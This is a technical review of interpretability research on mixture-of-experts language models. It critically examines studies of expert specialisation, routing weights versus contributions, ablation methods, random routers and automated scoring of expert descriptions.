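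The prompts in a pair presumably shared much of their wording, so their similar routing isn't very surprising. But Wang and colleagues also found that gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts in its later layers for two unrelated texts, a question from a difficult academic test and a Wikipedia passage about Wimbledon.

The other experts in those layers would look idle in a usage chart, but the model needed them for answers. Wang and colleagues tested this by pruning. They wrote a single paragraph, found the 12 of 32 experts that the model used most on it in each of the last layers, and removed the other 20. With the last two layers pruned this way, the model's prediction error on prompts about four different topics rose by less than 10%. When they added answers after the prompts, the error rose substantially, whether or not gpt-oss had written the answers.

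They explain this by noting that gpt-oss begins every answer with the same few formatting tokens, and that states in the last layers already reflect this fixed opening while the model is still processing its input. Consistent with this explanation, removing the chat formatting reduced the effect, and an instruction-tuned model that doesn't write out its reasoning showed nothing comparable. In several other models, unrelated texts converged on the same experts only after Wang and colleagues repeated each text up to 12 times. Repetition strengthens the part of the state that all of a text's tokens share.

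### A standing committee?

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that a small "standing committee" of experts does most of the processing in every domain. They examined OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has two shared experts that process every token, which its designers added so that the others could specialise.

The texts came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains such as physics, humanities, and business and law. For each layer, the method has four steps:

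1. Record the router's weights for all experts at the last token of each question.
2. Average the weights over each domain and rank the experts.
3. Keep the experts that rank in the top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains, which here means at least eight of the nine.
4. Among these, select the experts for which no other has both a better average rank and a steadier one.

The top-$k$ sets of different domains had an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.87 in all three models. In a model with $k = 8$, two domains that share seven of their top eight experts have an overlap of 7/9, or 0.78, so most pairs must have shared seven or all eight. Two random sets of 8 from 64 experts would share one expert on average and have an overlap of about 0.07. In the layers that Wang, Xu and colleagues single out, committees of two to five experts received between 30% and 70.5% of the total weight.

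These numbers are far from chance, but the choice of the last token may explain many of them. Every MMLU question has the same format. If the prompts all ended with a cue such as "Answer:", as such prompts often do, the method compared the same token in the same role in all nine domains, and under the geometric account that token would go to similar experts each time. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also attribute the committee to information that the states share, possibly from the common syntax of the test questions.

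Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 samples of web text in ten languages, sorted into four groups. They again found small committees, with 12% to 66% of the weight, and concluded that the phenomenon doesn't depend on multiple-choice questions. But the members mostly changed. In the 14 layers for which they list committees on both kinds of text, the web committees have 28 members in total, and only 8 of these are also in the MMLU committee of the same layer. About one would be expected by chance. So the committees share some members, but most of the experts that stay in the committee across school subjects don't stay in it across kinds of text. A permanent core that took most of the weight on all text would also be hard to reconcile with load balancing.

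The committees also depend on the number of active experts. When Wang, Xu and colleagues ran OLMoE with six experts per token instead of eight, only 39% of the old committee members remained on average.

They also claim that committee members handle reasoning and syntax while the other experts supply specialist knowledge. Their evidence is a chart of the tokens that repeatedly activate each committee member in at least three of the nine domains. The chart includes "Which", "Suppose" and "the" but no chemical symbols. However, chemical symbols seldom occur in as many as three domains, so the three-domain requirement would have excluded them wherever the router sent them. An expert that processes the word "Suppose" also isn't necessarily involved in reasoning.

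Wang, Xu and colleagues suppressed the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The share of correct MMLU answers fell from 39% to 12%, 9% or 3%, depending on the layer, and the model often gave no answer. The committees evidently matter for these questions. However, the researchers acknowledge that they did not compare these results with the effect of suppressing other experts, chosen at random or matched for how often they run. Removing the experts with the most weight could do similar damage even if every expert in the layer had a narrow speciality.

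### Specialised inputs and specialised outputs

An expert's inputs can look ordinary even when its outputs are specialised. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) measure inputs and outputs separately. They use the vectors in the output matrix to sort the model's vocabulary into clusters of related tokens, and repeat this with 10, 50, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 clusters. The clusters are very broad when there are only 10, but with 5,000, one contains "bee", "bees" and "Honey".

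For expert $i$, let $P_i(c)$ be the share of its tokens that fall in cluster $c$, and let $Q(c)$ be the average of these shares over all experts in the layer. The specialisation score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two:

$$S_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c P_i(c)\log_2\frac{P_i(c)}{M(c)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_i + Q).$$

The score is 0 for an expert that matches the layer average and 1 for one that shares no cluster with it. Intermediate scores are lower than one might expect. If two clusters each make up half of the layer's tokens, an expert that draws 90% of its tokens from one of them scores only 0.15.

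A small sample can produce a positive score by chance. An expert that received 100 tokens can cover at most 100 of the 5,000 clusters, so it would look specialised even if the router had picked its tokens at random. Herbst and colleagues therefore simulate a random expert, which draws the same number of tokens from the layer average, and subtract its expected score. Most of the plots in the earlier sections lack such a null baseline.

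The input score uses the tokens that the expert received. The output score uses the tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the expert's output. The table shows both scores for three OLMoE experts that Herbst and colleagues chose as case studies.

| Expert's apparent role | Input, 10 clusters | Input, 5,000 clusters | Output, 10 clusters | Output, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
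| Terms from role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Fragments of Asian and African names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The role-playing expert mostly receives words such as "and", "of" and "into", so a list of its input tokens would look like noise, but its outputs favour "raid", "spell" and "Damage". The expert for names has the opposite pattern, with distinctive inputs and varied outputs.

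Across OLMoE's late layers, the output scores are much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform fine-grained tasks, such as closing LaTeX brackets, rather than acting as broad domain specialists or token processors. They support this with labels that a language model wrote for hundreds of experts, and with an attribution test on OLMoE.

The comparison between 10 and 5,000 clusters is weaker evidence than it looks. If each fine cluster lies inside a broad one, splitting the clusters can't lower the divergence. The clusters here aren't exactly nested, but the same tendency applies, so some rise from 10 to 5,000 was likely for almost any expert. A large rise does show preferences within the broad clusters, but it doesn't show that these preferences form one task. An expert that promoted both closing brackets and the names of spices would also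 have a low divergence with 10 clusters and a high one with 5,000.

The increase with depth may also arise because the logit lens works better on late layers than on early ones. For early layers, Herbst and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the input scores. They also label one expert in layer 4 as mostly handling patents and legal documents, and they say it comes close to a domain expert.

### Bundles of unrelated features

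To test for bundles, researchers need units smaller than a domain and more informative than a token, which sparse autoencoders can supply. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that converts a model's state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the state from that list. Each position in the list is called a feature and tends to be active for one recognisable concept. Lasy and colleagues used 131,072 features for gpt-oss-20b, with either 64 or 128 active at a time.

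Lasy and colleagues argue that text contains far more fine-grained topics than a layer has experts, so each expert must take several. They expect the topics that share an expert to be unrelated, for two reasons. First, unrelated topics seldom occur together, so one expert can process both with little interference. Second, load balancing over small batches spreads each subject over many experts. The second reason may apply less to OLMoE, one of the two models they tested, because it was trained on large batches of 4 million tokens.

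The test has three steps:

1. For each expert, find the 20 features that best predict when the router selects it, assigning no feature to more than one expert.
2. Have a language model describe each feature from examples, and group the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.
3. Count how many clusters the expert's 20 features occupy.

Lasy and colleagues argue that the count would be 1 if each expert had a single domain, and would approach 20 if an expert's features were all unrelated. Twenty features placed at random in 50 clusters of equal size would occupy $50\,(1 - (49/50)^{20})$ clusters on average, or about 16.6. The averages in the deepest layer tested were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE. Lasy and colleagues take this as evidence for bundles, but note that an expert's features are more closely related than a random selection. One of their explanations describes an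 expert as active for both C and C++ preprocessor directives and "spices and herbs".

The result rules out experts with one very narrow topic. It is weaker evidence against experts that specialise in broad domains. With 50 clusters covering everything in the text, a domain such as computing would probably span several, so an expert that handled only computing could still score 5 or 6 rather than 1. The random value may also be too high. If ten of the clusters held 60% of the features and the other forty held the rest, a random selection of features would occupy about 14.4 clusters. Shuffling the actual features among the experts would have given a safer baseline.

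The count also doesn't measure how evenly an expert's features are spread across clusters. An expert with two features in each of ten clusters scores 10, and so does an expert with eleven features in one cluster and one in each of nine others. A reader would call the second a specialist, despite its features in other clusters.

Some earlier findings seem to conflict with bundles. Lasy and colleagues mention models with experts that are most active on particular languages, and models that still wrote code almost as well after losing half their experts. They answer that these results show what an expert takes part in, but that it may do other things too. For instance, Spanish may be a small part of the work of an expert that often runs on Spanish text.

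### A few themes per expert

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, also use sparse autoencoder features but reach a more orderly picture. They apply the autoencoder to the output of the expert layer, which is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs. With $g_j$ as the routing weight of expert $j$, $u_j$ as its output, and $w_i$ and $b_i$ as the autoencoder's vector and constant for feature $i$, the activation of an active feature is

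$$f_i = \sum_j g_j\,(w_i \cdot u_j) + b_i.$$

Each term in the sum is one expert's contribution. Suppose three experts contribute 3.0, 0.9 and −0.4 to a feature. Zhuo and colleagues drop the negative term, so the first expert's share is 3.0/3.9, or 77%. They average these shares over the corpus, rescale them so that they add up to 1 across experts, and say that an expert dominates a feature if its share is at least 20%, compared with less than 1% if all 128 experts contributed equally.

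They applied this to three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with more than a million features in each. In every layer, over half of the features had exactly one dominant expert. The routing weights don't fully account for this concentration. In layer 30, the largest weight averaged 0.23, while the largest contribution share averaged 0.51.

Zhuo and colleagues then sampled up to 2,000 dominated features per expert in layer 30, had a language model describe them, and drew the descriptions as word clouds. For most experts, the words concentrated on a few themes. For one expert, 86.7% of the descriptions concerned Java development, compared with 1.9% in a sample from the other experts. The corresponding figures were 78.6% and 3.5% for an expert on front-end web code, 78.1% and 2.0% for one on geometry, and 59.1% and 6.7% for one on arithmetic and polynomials. Zhuo and colleagues give these percentages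 for only four experts, and chose the themes after reading the word clouds.

A language model also gave all 128 experts short labels and sorted the labels into eleven groups. The computing group had 28 experts, and the mathematics and reasoning group had 20. Another 36 experts were in three groups that aren't subjects: text form, language, and entities and identifiers. So more than a quarter of the layer's experts fit the token account better than the domain account.

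A plot of the tokens sent to an expert can miss the themes of the expert's features. Expert 72 receives mostly "the", "and" and "of", but its features concern two unrelated themes, algorithms and physical exercise. One feature is active only at the "<=" sign in a binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list, so the algorithm theme would appear on a token list as a stray symbol.

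### Models, measures or words

Bundles of unrelated features and experts with a few themes sound like opposite findings, but the two studies differ in almost every choice.

| | Lasy and colleagues | Zhuo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer | 32 (gpt-oss-20b) and 64 (OLMoE) | 128 (Qwen3-30B-A3B) |
| Total features per layer | 131,072 and 32,768 | 1,048,576 |
| Features examined per expert | 20 | Up to 2,000 |
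| What links a feature to an expert | It predicts that the router selects the expert | The expert supplies at least 20% of it on average |
| How they summarise the features | Number of clusters occupied | Most frequent words in the descriptions |

Differences between the models may explain part of the disagreement. Each expert in a model with 128 experts has fewer topics to cover than in a model with 32, so related topics could be easier to keep together. Herbst and colleagues likewise found that their labels fitted best in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the sparsest of the three models they labelled. But neither Lasy and colleagues nor Zhuo and colleagues ran their method on the other's models.

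The measures probably matter more. The router may select an expert for recipes even though the expert contributes little to any recipe feature, and only the first method would count that selection. A dictionary of a million features can also split Java into hundreds of separate features, such as "Java import statements" and "JDBC generated keys", each counted once. The 86.7% is a share of features, so it doesn't show that Java makes up most of the tokens the expert processes. Word clouds then make the largest theme more prominent, because words that occur only once or twice are barely visible.

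Some of the conflict is over what counts as a specialist. For example, an expert might have 12 features about Java, which fall into three clusters, and 8 about unrelated things, each in its own cluster. Lasy and colleagues would count 11 clusters, almost exactly their average, and call the expert a bundle. Zhuo and colleagues would find that 60% of its features concern Java, about the same share as for their arithmetic expert, and call it a Java expert.

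The line between a task and a bundle is also unclear. Herbst and colleagues describe an OLMoE expert that was labelled as completing common abbreviations, but the label fitted poorly. The expert promotes "e" after "i", as in "i.e.", but also "swers" after "An" and "ungle" after "j". It also adds the colon after a computer's drive letter. This could be a bundle of unrelated strings or the single task of finishing a string from its first characters, and a list of the tokens the expert receives would fit both descriptions.

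## Does being routed to an expert mean that the expert shaped the output?

A routing plot shows which expert the router selected for each token. A selected expert helped to produce the answer only if its output noticeably changed the token's state and that change affected the prediction, but readers tend to assume that selection is enough.

### A large weight on a small output

Suppose experts A and B both process a token. A has a routing weight of 0.7 and returns a vector of length 0.1, while B has a weight of 0.3 and returns a vector of length 4. The layer multiplies each vector by its expert's weight, so A contributes a vector of length 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and B contributes one of length 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. A plot that colours each token by its highest-weighted expert would show A, although B's contribution is about 17 times as large.

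Herbst and colleagues use this product, which we can call the contribution norm:

$$c_i(x) = g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert_2$$

The double bars stand for the vector's length, or norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Herbst and colleagues point out that an expert selected to process a token may still return something close to zero. So to find passages that show what an expert does, they ranked text by the largest contribution norm the expert had at any token, rather than by the expert's weight.

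A large contribution can still have little or no effect on the output. If B moves the state by 1.2 and a third expert moves it by 1.1 in the opposite direction, the state ends up only 0.1 from where it was. An update can also raise the scores of all words equally, which leaves their probabilities unchanged. A later layer can also overwrite the update. The contribution norm is a better guide than the weight, but it measures the size of the update, not its effect on the answer.

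### A trigger and a target

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether experts push the model towards particular words. They picked 10 experts at random from each of layers 4, 9 and 14 of OLMoE. For each expert, they had a language model write 20 prompts from a written label of the expert's role, then checked the prompts by hand. Each prompt has a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should push the model towards. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room".

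They scored the experts by direct logit attribution, which estimates how much a component's update adds to one word's final score:

$$A_{v \to t} = \text{LN}_{\text{linear}}(v) \cdot u_t$$

Here $v$ is the expert's weighted output, $u_t$ is the vector for word $t$ in the output matrix, and $\text{LN}_{\text{linear}}$ is a linear approximation to the model's last rescaling step. For most prompts, the expert ranked first or at least in the top eight among its layer's contributors to the target word. On control prompts, which were meant for other experts in the same layer, the expert did not run in 80% of cases.

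Both results need a baseline. OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts on each token, and the other 56 contribute exactly zero. Any expert that runs and raises the target word's score at all must therefore rank in the top eight, so readers can infer much about the size of the increase only if the expert ranks first. If the layer used its experts evenly, a randomly chosen expert would not run on 87.5% of tokens. If the 80% refers to one token per prompt, as seems likely, the experts ran on the control prompts slightly more often than expected by chance.

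The remaining result is that the experts ran consistently on their own prompts and seldom on the others. This is good evidence that the labels predict when an expert is selected. Herbst and colleagues go further and say the test captures the model's "true causal mechanics", but they changed nothing inside the model.

Direct logit attribution measures only an expert's direct effect on the word scores and misses its effects through later layers. Suppose an expert adds 2.0 to the score of "room", and a later layer responds to that update by subtracting 1.5. The attribution is 2.0, but removing the expert would lower the score by only 0.5. Attribution can also understate an expert's effect. An expert in layer 4 might add nothing to "room" itself but mark the phrase as an idiom, and an expert in layer 9 might need that mark to produce "room". The layer-4 expert's attribution would be zero, yet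 removing it would change the answer. An intervention includes both indirect effects because the later layers run again on the altered state. The impact statement in the same paper recommends checking expert labels with ablations.

### Driver experts

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, did intervene. They distinguish domain experts, which the router favours on one kind of text, from driver experts, which strongly affect the prediction. They tested Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen-MoE on television dialogue labelled by emotion, MMLU questions and school mathematics problems.

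They score how strongly an expert belongs to a domain by $S = (1-H)\,A$, where $A$ is how often the expert runs on that domain and $H$ is the average of $-p \log p$, with $p$ as the expert's routing weight. The score is meant to reward experts that the router selects often and with certainty. But $-p \log p$ is small when $p$ is near either 0 or 1. With natural logarithms, an expert that always runs with a weight of 0.01 scores 0.95, while one that always runs with a weight of 0.9 scores only 0.91.

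To find driver experts, Hu and colleagues change an expert's router score by 1, run the model again, and measure how much the next-word probabilities change. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the probabilities are unchanged. By this measure, driver experts have the most influence in the middle layers.

This is better evidence than attribution, but the weights of the selected experts usually add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. In the earlier example, adding 1 to A's router score raises A's weight from 0.70 to 0.86 and lowers B's from 0.30 to 0.14. A's contribution rises only from 0.07 to 0.09, while B's drops from 1.2 to 0.54. If the prediction changes, A will appear responsible, even though the effect came almost entirely from lowering B's weight. The problem is worst in Mixtral, where exactly two experts run on each token.

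Hu and colleagues then weakened or strengthened whole groups of experts by multiplying their router scores by a factor such as 0.8 or 1.2. The table shows accuracy on the mathematics problems.

| Model | Unchanged | Domain experts weakened | Driver experts weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 80.1% | 78.1% | 75.2% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 84.6% | 81.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen-MoE | 81.2% | 80.4% | 75.0% |

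Weakening the driver experts hurt performance more than weakening the domain experts in all three models, so an expert's preference for a domain and its influence on the answer seem to be different things. On MMLU, however, weakening the domain experts reduced accuracy slightly more in two of the three models.

The results include no comparison with random experts that run equally often, so it isn't clear how much of the damage is specific to driver experts. The test is also somewhat circular, because it selects experts whose router scores affect the output and then confirms their importance by changing their router scores. The figures for strengthening are less reliable, because the mathematics rows for domain and driver experts are identical to four decimal places in all three models, which looks like a copying error.

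### Removing and rewriting single experts

Small models allow cleaner interventions. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) studies models with about 80 million parameters and 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. The router reduces a token's state to a vector of 64 numbers and selects the experts whose learned vectors, called centroids, point in the most similar direction. Each expert reads the state along one direction and writes to it along another. Passing the writing direction through the output matrix shows which words the expert promotes. One expert promotes "before", "after" and "prior", and another promotes European capitals.

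They tried four interventions:

- Knockout sets the vectors of an expert that ran on the prompt to zero. After "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", knocking out one expert in layer 6 cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%.
- Suppression forbids the router to select an expert, so the next-best expert takes its place. Blocking one expert for time words reduced the probability of such words by 33.7%, and blocking one for geography reduced the probability of place names and similar words by 23.2%.
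- Surgery replaces the expert's writing direction. For the geography expert, this reduced the probability of geographic words by 45.8% on relevant prompts and changed nothing on control prompts.
- Steering moves a token's routing point towards an expert's centroid. Across 44 prompts, steering towards the time expert raised the probability of time words by a median of 321%.

Surgery is probably the best evidence that a particular expert is responsible for particular words, because it changes only that expert's output and leaves expert selection in that layer unchanged. Steering shows that the model can be pushed towards time words, but not that the expert was responsible for the time words in ordinary text. It also changes the scores of every expert in the layer, as Ternovtsii and Bilak acknowledge in explaining why steering towards two experts in the same layer works poorly.

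As a control for suppression, they blocked a random expert and found no effect. This control is weak because only 4 or 12 of the 1,024 experts run at a time, so a random one would almost certainly have been idle already. Blocking another expert that was running on the same token would have been a fairer comparison.

Suppressing two of the four experts tested, one for number words and one for connectives such as "Moreover", also had practically no effect. Ternovtsii and Bilak explain that the router rarely selected these experts on the test prompts. A routing log is most useful for ruling experts out, since it can't show that a selected expert mattered. If an expert didn't run on any token of a prompt, it can't have shaped the answer, whatever its label.

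The results come from favourable cases. On manual inspection, about 15% of the experts had a single clear meaning and 65% were moderately mixed. The paper calls all of them "monosemantic by construction" (built to have one meaning each), but an expert that writes along one direction can still promote unrelated words. Experts in large commercial models are also far more complicated than a pair of vectors.

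### Would other experts have done as well?

Removing an expert can have a large effect even though a substitute might have worked equally well. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested substitutes in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, using correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written for difficult mathematics problems. At each token, they replaced one layer's eight selected experts with another set of eight, ran the rest of the model, and recorded the probability of the next token in the solution. They repeated this with 32 alternative sets per token, drawn from the 32 experts with the highest router scores.

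The table shows the results for the last layer. A token is "confident" if the alternatives gave the correct next word an average probability above 0.9, and "fragile" if the average was 0.5 or lower.

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Probability with the selected experts | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best set tried | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
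| Selected set was the best of the 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

For more than three-quarters of the tokens, it hardly mattered which of these sets ran, so a plot that gives every token equal space mostly shows choices that made little difference. However, the sampling favours experts with high scores, so many of the alternative sets probably kept the expert with the largest weight. Although the exact set was replaceable, the result therefore doesn't show that each expert in it was.

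The router selected the best of 33 sets on 0.8% of fragile tokens, whereas a random guess would do so 3% of the time. But the selected set was among the best ten on 36.7% of fragile tokens, compared with 30.3% by chance, so it seems to be a middling choice that is rarely the best. The 20-point gap in probability somewhat overstates the router's failure, because the highest of 33 varying numbers will be well above the average even if no set is systematically better.

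Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to training. Let $C$ be the prediction error on a token, $s_j$ the router's score for expert $j$, and $h$ the combined output of the layer. If expert $j$ ran, the slope that training follows is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = g_j\,\big(\nabla_h C \cdot (E_j(x) - h)\big),$$

and if it didn't run, the slope is zero. Training therefore adjusts the scores of the experts that ran according to whether their outputs would reduce the error, but it never finds out what the others would have done with the same token. When a plot shows that the router preferred expert 12, this doesn't mean that the model compared expert 12 with the alternatives and found it better.

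### Routers that have learned nothing

Since 2021, researchers have been testing whether a good model needs a learned router at all, by taking the learning out of it.

Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, assigned each vocabulary item to a fixed expert before training. They compared the perplexity (lower is better) of this model with that of a Switch Transformer, a standard design whose learned router sends each token to one expert. Both models predicted Reddit comments and had one layer with 64 experts.

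| How the layer chooses an expert | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No choice (an ordinary model) | 24.90 |
| Learned router | 23.65 |
| A random fixed expert for each vocabulary item | 23.22 |
| The same expert for similar items | 23.90 |
| Different experts for similar items | 23.17 |
| By position in the text | 25.07 |

The random table did slightly better than the learned router. Its experts would also get a perfect score on OLMoE's measure of vocabulary specialisation, because every occurrence of a given token goes to the same expert. The design that sends similar tokens to the same expert would get the same score and produce the tidiest token lists, yet it did worse than random assignment. Roller and colleagues suggest that similar tokens need fine distinctions and so benefit from separate experts. The learned router did better in some of their other tests, including one with a much larger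 vocabulary.

In the same year, *Taming Sparsely Activated Transformer with Stochastic Experts* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2021) went further and made the choice random every time. In a translation test with two experts, a Switch Transformer did about as well with random routing as with learned routing. The paper also introduced THOR, which trains random pairs of experts to translate correctly and to produce similar outputs, and picks experts at random when it translates. On English to Vietnamese, THOR scored 34.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, against 31.7 for the Switch Transformer. Because THOR picks experts at random, a plot of its routing would contain no information about the text.

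Part of THOR's advantage must come from the agreement training, since ordinary models with comparable extra training also beat the Switch Transformer. In the two-expert test, the model with a learned router did no better than an ordinary model without experts. The test therefore shows that learned routing was useless in that setting, but not that random routing is generally as good as a useful router.

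The later experiments in *Self-Routing* separate these possibilities. A small language model with eight experts per layer reached a perplexity of 26.7 on Wikipedia text with a learned router, and 27.0 with a router whose random numbers stayed fixed during training. When the experts were chosen at random each time, perplexity was 34.6, slightly worse than the 33.6 of an ordinary model. So the router's choices had to depend consistently on the token, even if they weren't learned.

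A frozen random router still sends similar states to similar experts, for the geometric reasons in the previous section. The rest of the network trains while the router stays fixed, and can adjust the states so that the router separates them usefully. The resulting usage chart looks much like that of a learned router. In models trained without a load-balancing penalty, the busiest expert received 44.9% of the routed tokens under the frozen router and 45.3% under the learned one, averaged over layers. An even split would give 12.5%. Strong concentration in a usage chart is therefore not evidence that the router has learned anything. A frozen random router, with the rest of the model trained as usual, would be a stricter null baseline than experts that draw their tokens at random.

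*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026), a companion to their paper on interventions, compared five variants of their geometric router. Some sent each token through the experts once, and others several times. Over 15 training runs, perplexities ranged from 33.93 to 34.72, and all pairs of designs were statistically equivalent within a margin of about one point. An ordinary model with the same computation per token scored 34.49, in the middle of this range, so the designs may be equivalent partly because the experts added little at this scale. A frozen random router scored 35.03 in a single run, which is worse than the ordinary model and less favourable than the result in *Self-Routing*.

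Experts can still matter when the routing is arbitrary. If training sends "plaintiff" to expert 12 every time, expert 12 learns how to process "plaintiff", even if the assignment was random. In the same kind of model where routing designs were interchangeable, rewriting one expert nearly halved the probability of geographic words. Good performance with an arbitrary router undermines the inference that the router discovered natural categories, but it leaves open whether a particular expert affected a particular answer.

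### What an ablation can miss

An expert can contribute to the output even if ablating (removing) it doesn't change the answer. Suppose "room" leads the next candidate by 4 points, and two experts each add 3 points to its score. Removing either expert leaves "room" ahead by 1, but removing both makes the model choose another word. Later layers may also compensate for part of the missing update. An unchanged answer after removing one expert is therefore weak evidence that the expert contributed nothing.

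Removing groups of experts can reveal such backups. Ternovtsii and Bilak found that blocking the time expert together with 99 of its neighbours reduced the probability of time words by 33.4%, about the same as the 33.7% for blocking it alone. The neighbours therefore don't seem to have acted as backups, though attention or other layers could still have compensated.

The result also depends on what the layer does after an expert is removed. In the opening example, expert A had a weight of 0.7 but contributed only 0.07. If an experimenter sets A's output to zero and leaves the weights alone, the state hardly changes. If the layer instead rescales the remaining weight to 1, B's contribution rises from 1.2 to 4, and A will look important although it did almost nothing. If the router selects the next-best expert instead, the test compares A with that expert rather than with A's absence. Researchers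 who report disabling an expert should specify which method they used.

The opposite error is to mistake general damage for a specific role. Removing an expert's contribution may give the later layers a state unlike any they received during training, when the usual number of experts always contributed. The model may then fail because the state is unfamiliar, not because it lacks the information that the expert normally supplies. In the knockout tests by Ternovtsii and Bilak, the largest average disturbance came from the first layer, although their labels place the most specific meanings in the last layers. A disturbance in the first layer passes through all the others, so it can be large whatever the expert's role.

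Replacing the expert's output with its average over other text, instead of zero, keeps the state closer to what the later layers normally receive. The swaps by Yoon and colleagues also disrupt the model less than zeroing does, because every position still has a working expert, but even these combinations may not have occurred in training.

The most useful control is to remove a different expert that ran on the same tokens and had a similar contribution norm. If removing the supposed legal expert harms answers about law much more than removing the matched expert does, and both removals do similar harm on other topics, then general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the difference.

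## How are explanations of routing scored?

A researcher should have good reason to call an expert "the legal expert" before removing it to see what changes. One way to test such a label is to see whether a reader who knows nothing else about the expert can use it to predict where the expert ran in unfamiliar text. Detection scoring automates this test, using language models both to write the label and to make the predictions.

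Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced the method for sparse autoencoder features. They argue that a description should work as a yes-or-no classifier of text. For an expert, the steps are:

1. Record passages in which the router selected the expert and passages in which it did not.
2. Show some of them to a language model, the explainer, which writes a description of when the expert runs.
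3. Give the description to another model, the scorer, along with passages that the explainer has not seen. The scorer decides which of them fit the description.
4. Compare these decisions with the routing log.

The comparison gives two numbers. Precision, $P$, is the share of the accepted passages in which the expert really ran. Recall, $R$, is the share of the expert's passages that the scorer accepted. The F1 score combines them:

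$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose the expert ran in 15 of 100 passages, and the scorer accepts 20 passages, 10 of them correctly. Precision is 0.50, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.57.

An F1 score needs a null baseline, because a guesser who ignores the description can also score well. If the expert ran in a share $p$ of the passages, a guesser who always answers yes has a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, so

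$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot p \cdot 1}{p+1} = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

If a share $p$ of the passages is positive, a guesser who answers yes at random to a share $q$ of them gets an F1 score of $2pq/(p+q)$. This rises with $q$, so the best strategy for someone who doesn't read the text is to always answer yes, which scores 0.67 when half the passages are positive and 0.26 when 15% are.

### How RouterInterp describes an expert

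Lasy and colleagues developed RouterInterp for experts that handle several unrelated features. They worry that examples picked by a single criterion, such as routing weight, will mostly show an expert's dominant use. RouterInterp therefore finds the features that lead the router to select an expert and collects examples for each feature separately.

The first step uses the routing margin, $m_i = h_i - \tau_i$, where $h_i$ is expert $i$'s router score and $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. In the earlier routing example, experts A to D had scores of 1.2, 0.3, 2.0 and −0.5, and the router selected two, so $k = 2$. A needed a score above 0.3 to be selected, so its margin was 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, while B needed a score above 1.2, so its margin was 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.9.

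For each active feature $f$, RouterInterp estimates how much the margin would drop without that feature. It keeps only the positive estimates, $c_{if}^+$, and compares their averages on two sets of tokens:

$$S_{if} = \mathbb{E}[c_{if}^+ \mid i \text{ selected}] - \mathbb{E}[c_{if}^+ \mid i \text{ not selected}].$$

A feature that adds 0.6 to the margin on the expert's own tokens and 0.1 on other tokens scores 0.5. Each expert keeps its 45 highest-scoring features.

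In the second step, RouterInterp collects two sets of passages for each feature. The feature is active in both sets, but the router selects the expert only in the first. Comparing them helps show what context, besides the feature, is needed for the router to select the expert. In the third step, the language model Claude Sonnet 5 reads all the groups, merges those that overlap and writes a single description.

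The description of one randomly chosen expert in gpt-oss-20b covers words for injuries such as "bruised", the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as "diode". It also covers technical and structured writing from programming, mathematics, science, law and academia, including the punctuation. The explainer's instructions warn against catch-alls like "technical text", but this description would fit a great many passages.

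Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scores each expert's description. It gets 15 windows of text in which the expert ran, with the expert's tokens highlighted, and 85 in which the expert never ran, with a similar number of random tokens highlighted. For each window, it rates from 0 to 4 how well at least one highlighted token, in its context, fits the description. A rating of 2 or more counts as a yes.

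| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Short labels based on the strongest passages | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The second row is the method of Herbst and colleagues, which Lasy and colleagues reran for comparison.

The token lists do little better than always predicting that the expert ran. A list gives that prediction if it contains any highlighted token. The lists are based on raw counts, so most probably include "the" and the comma and would give the same prediction for almost any window.

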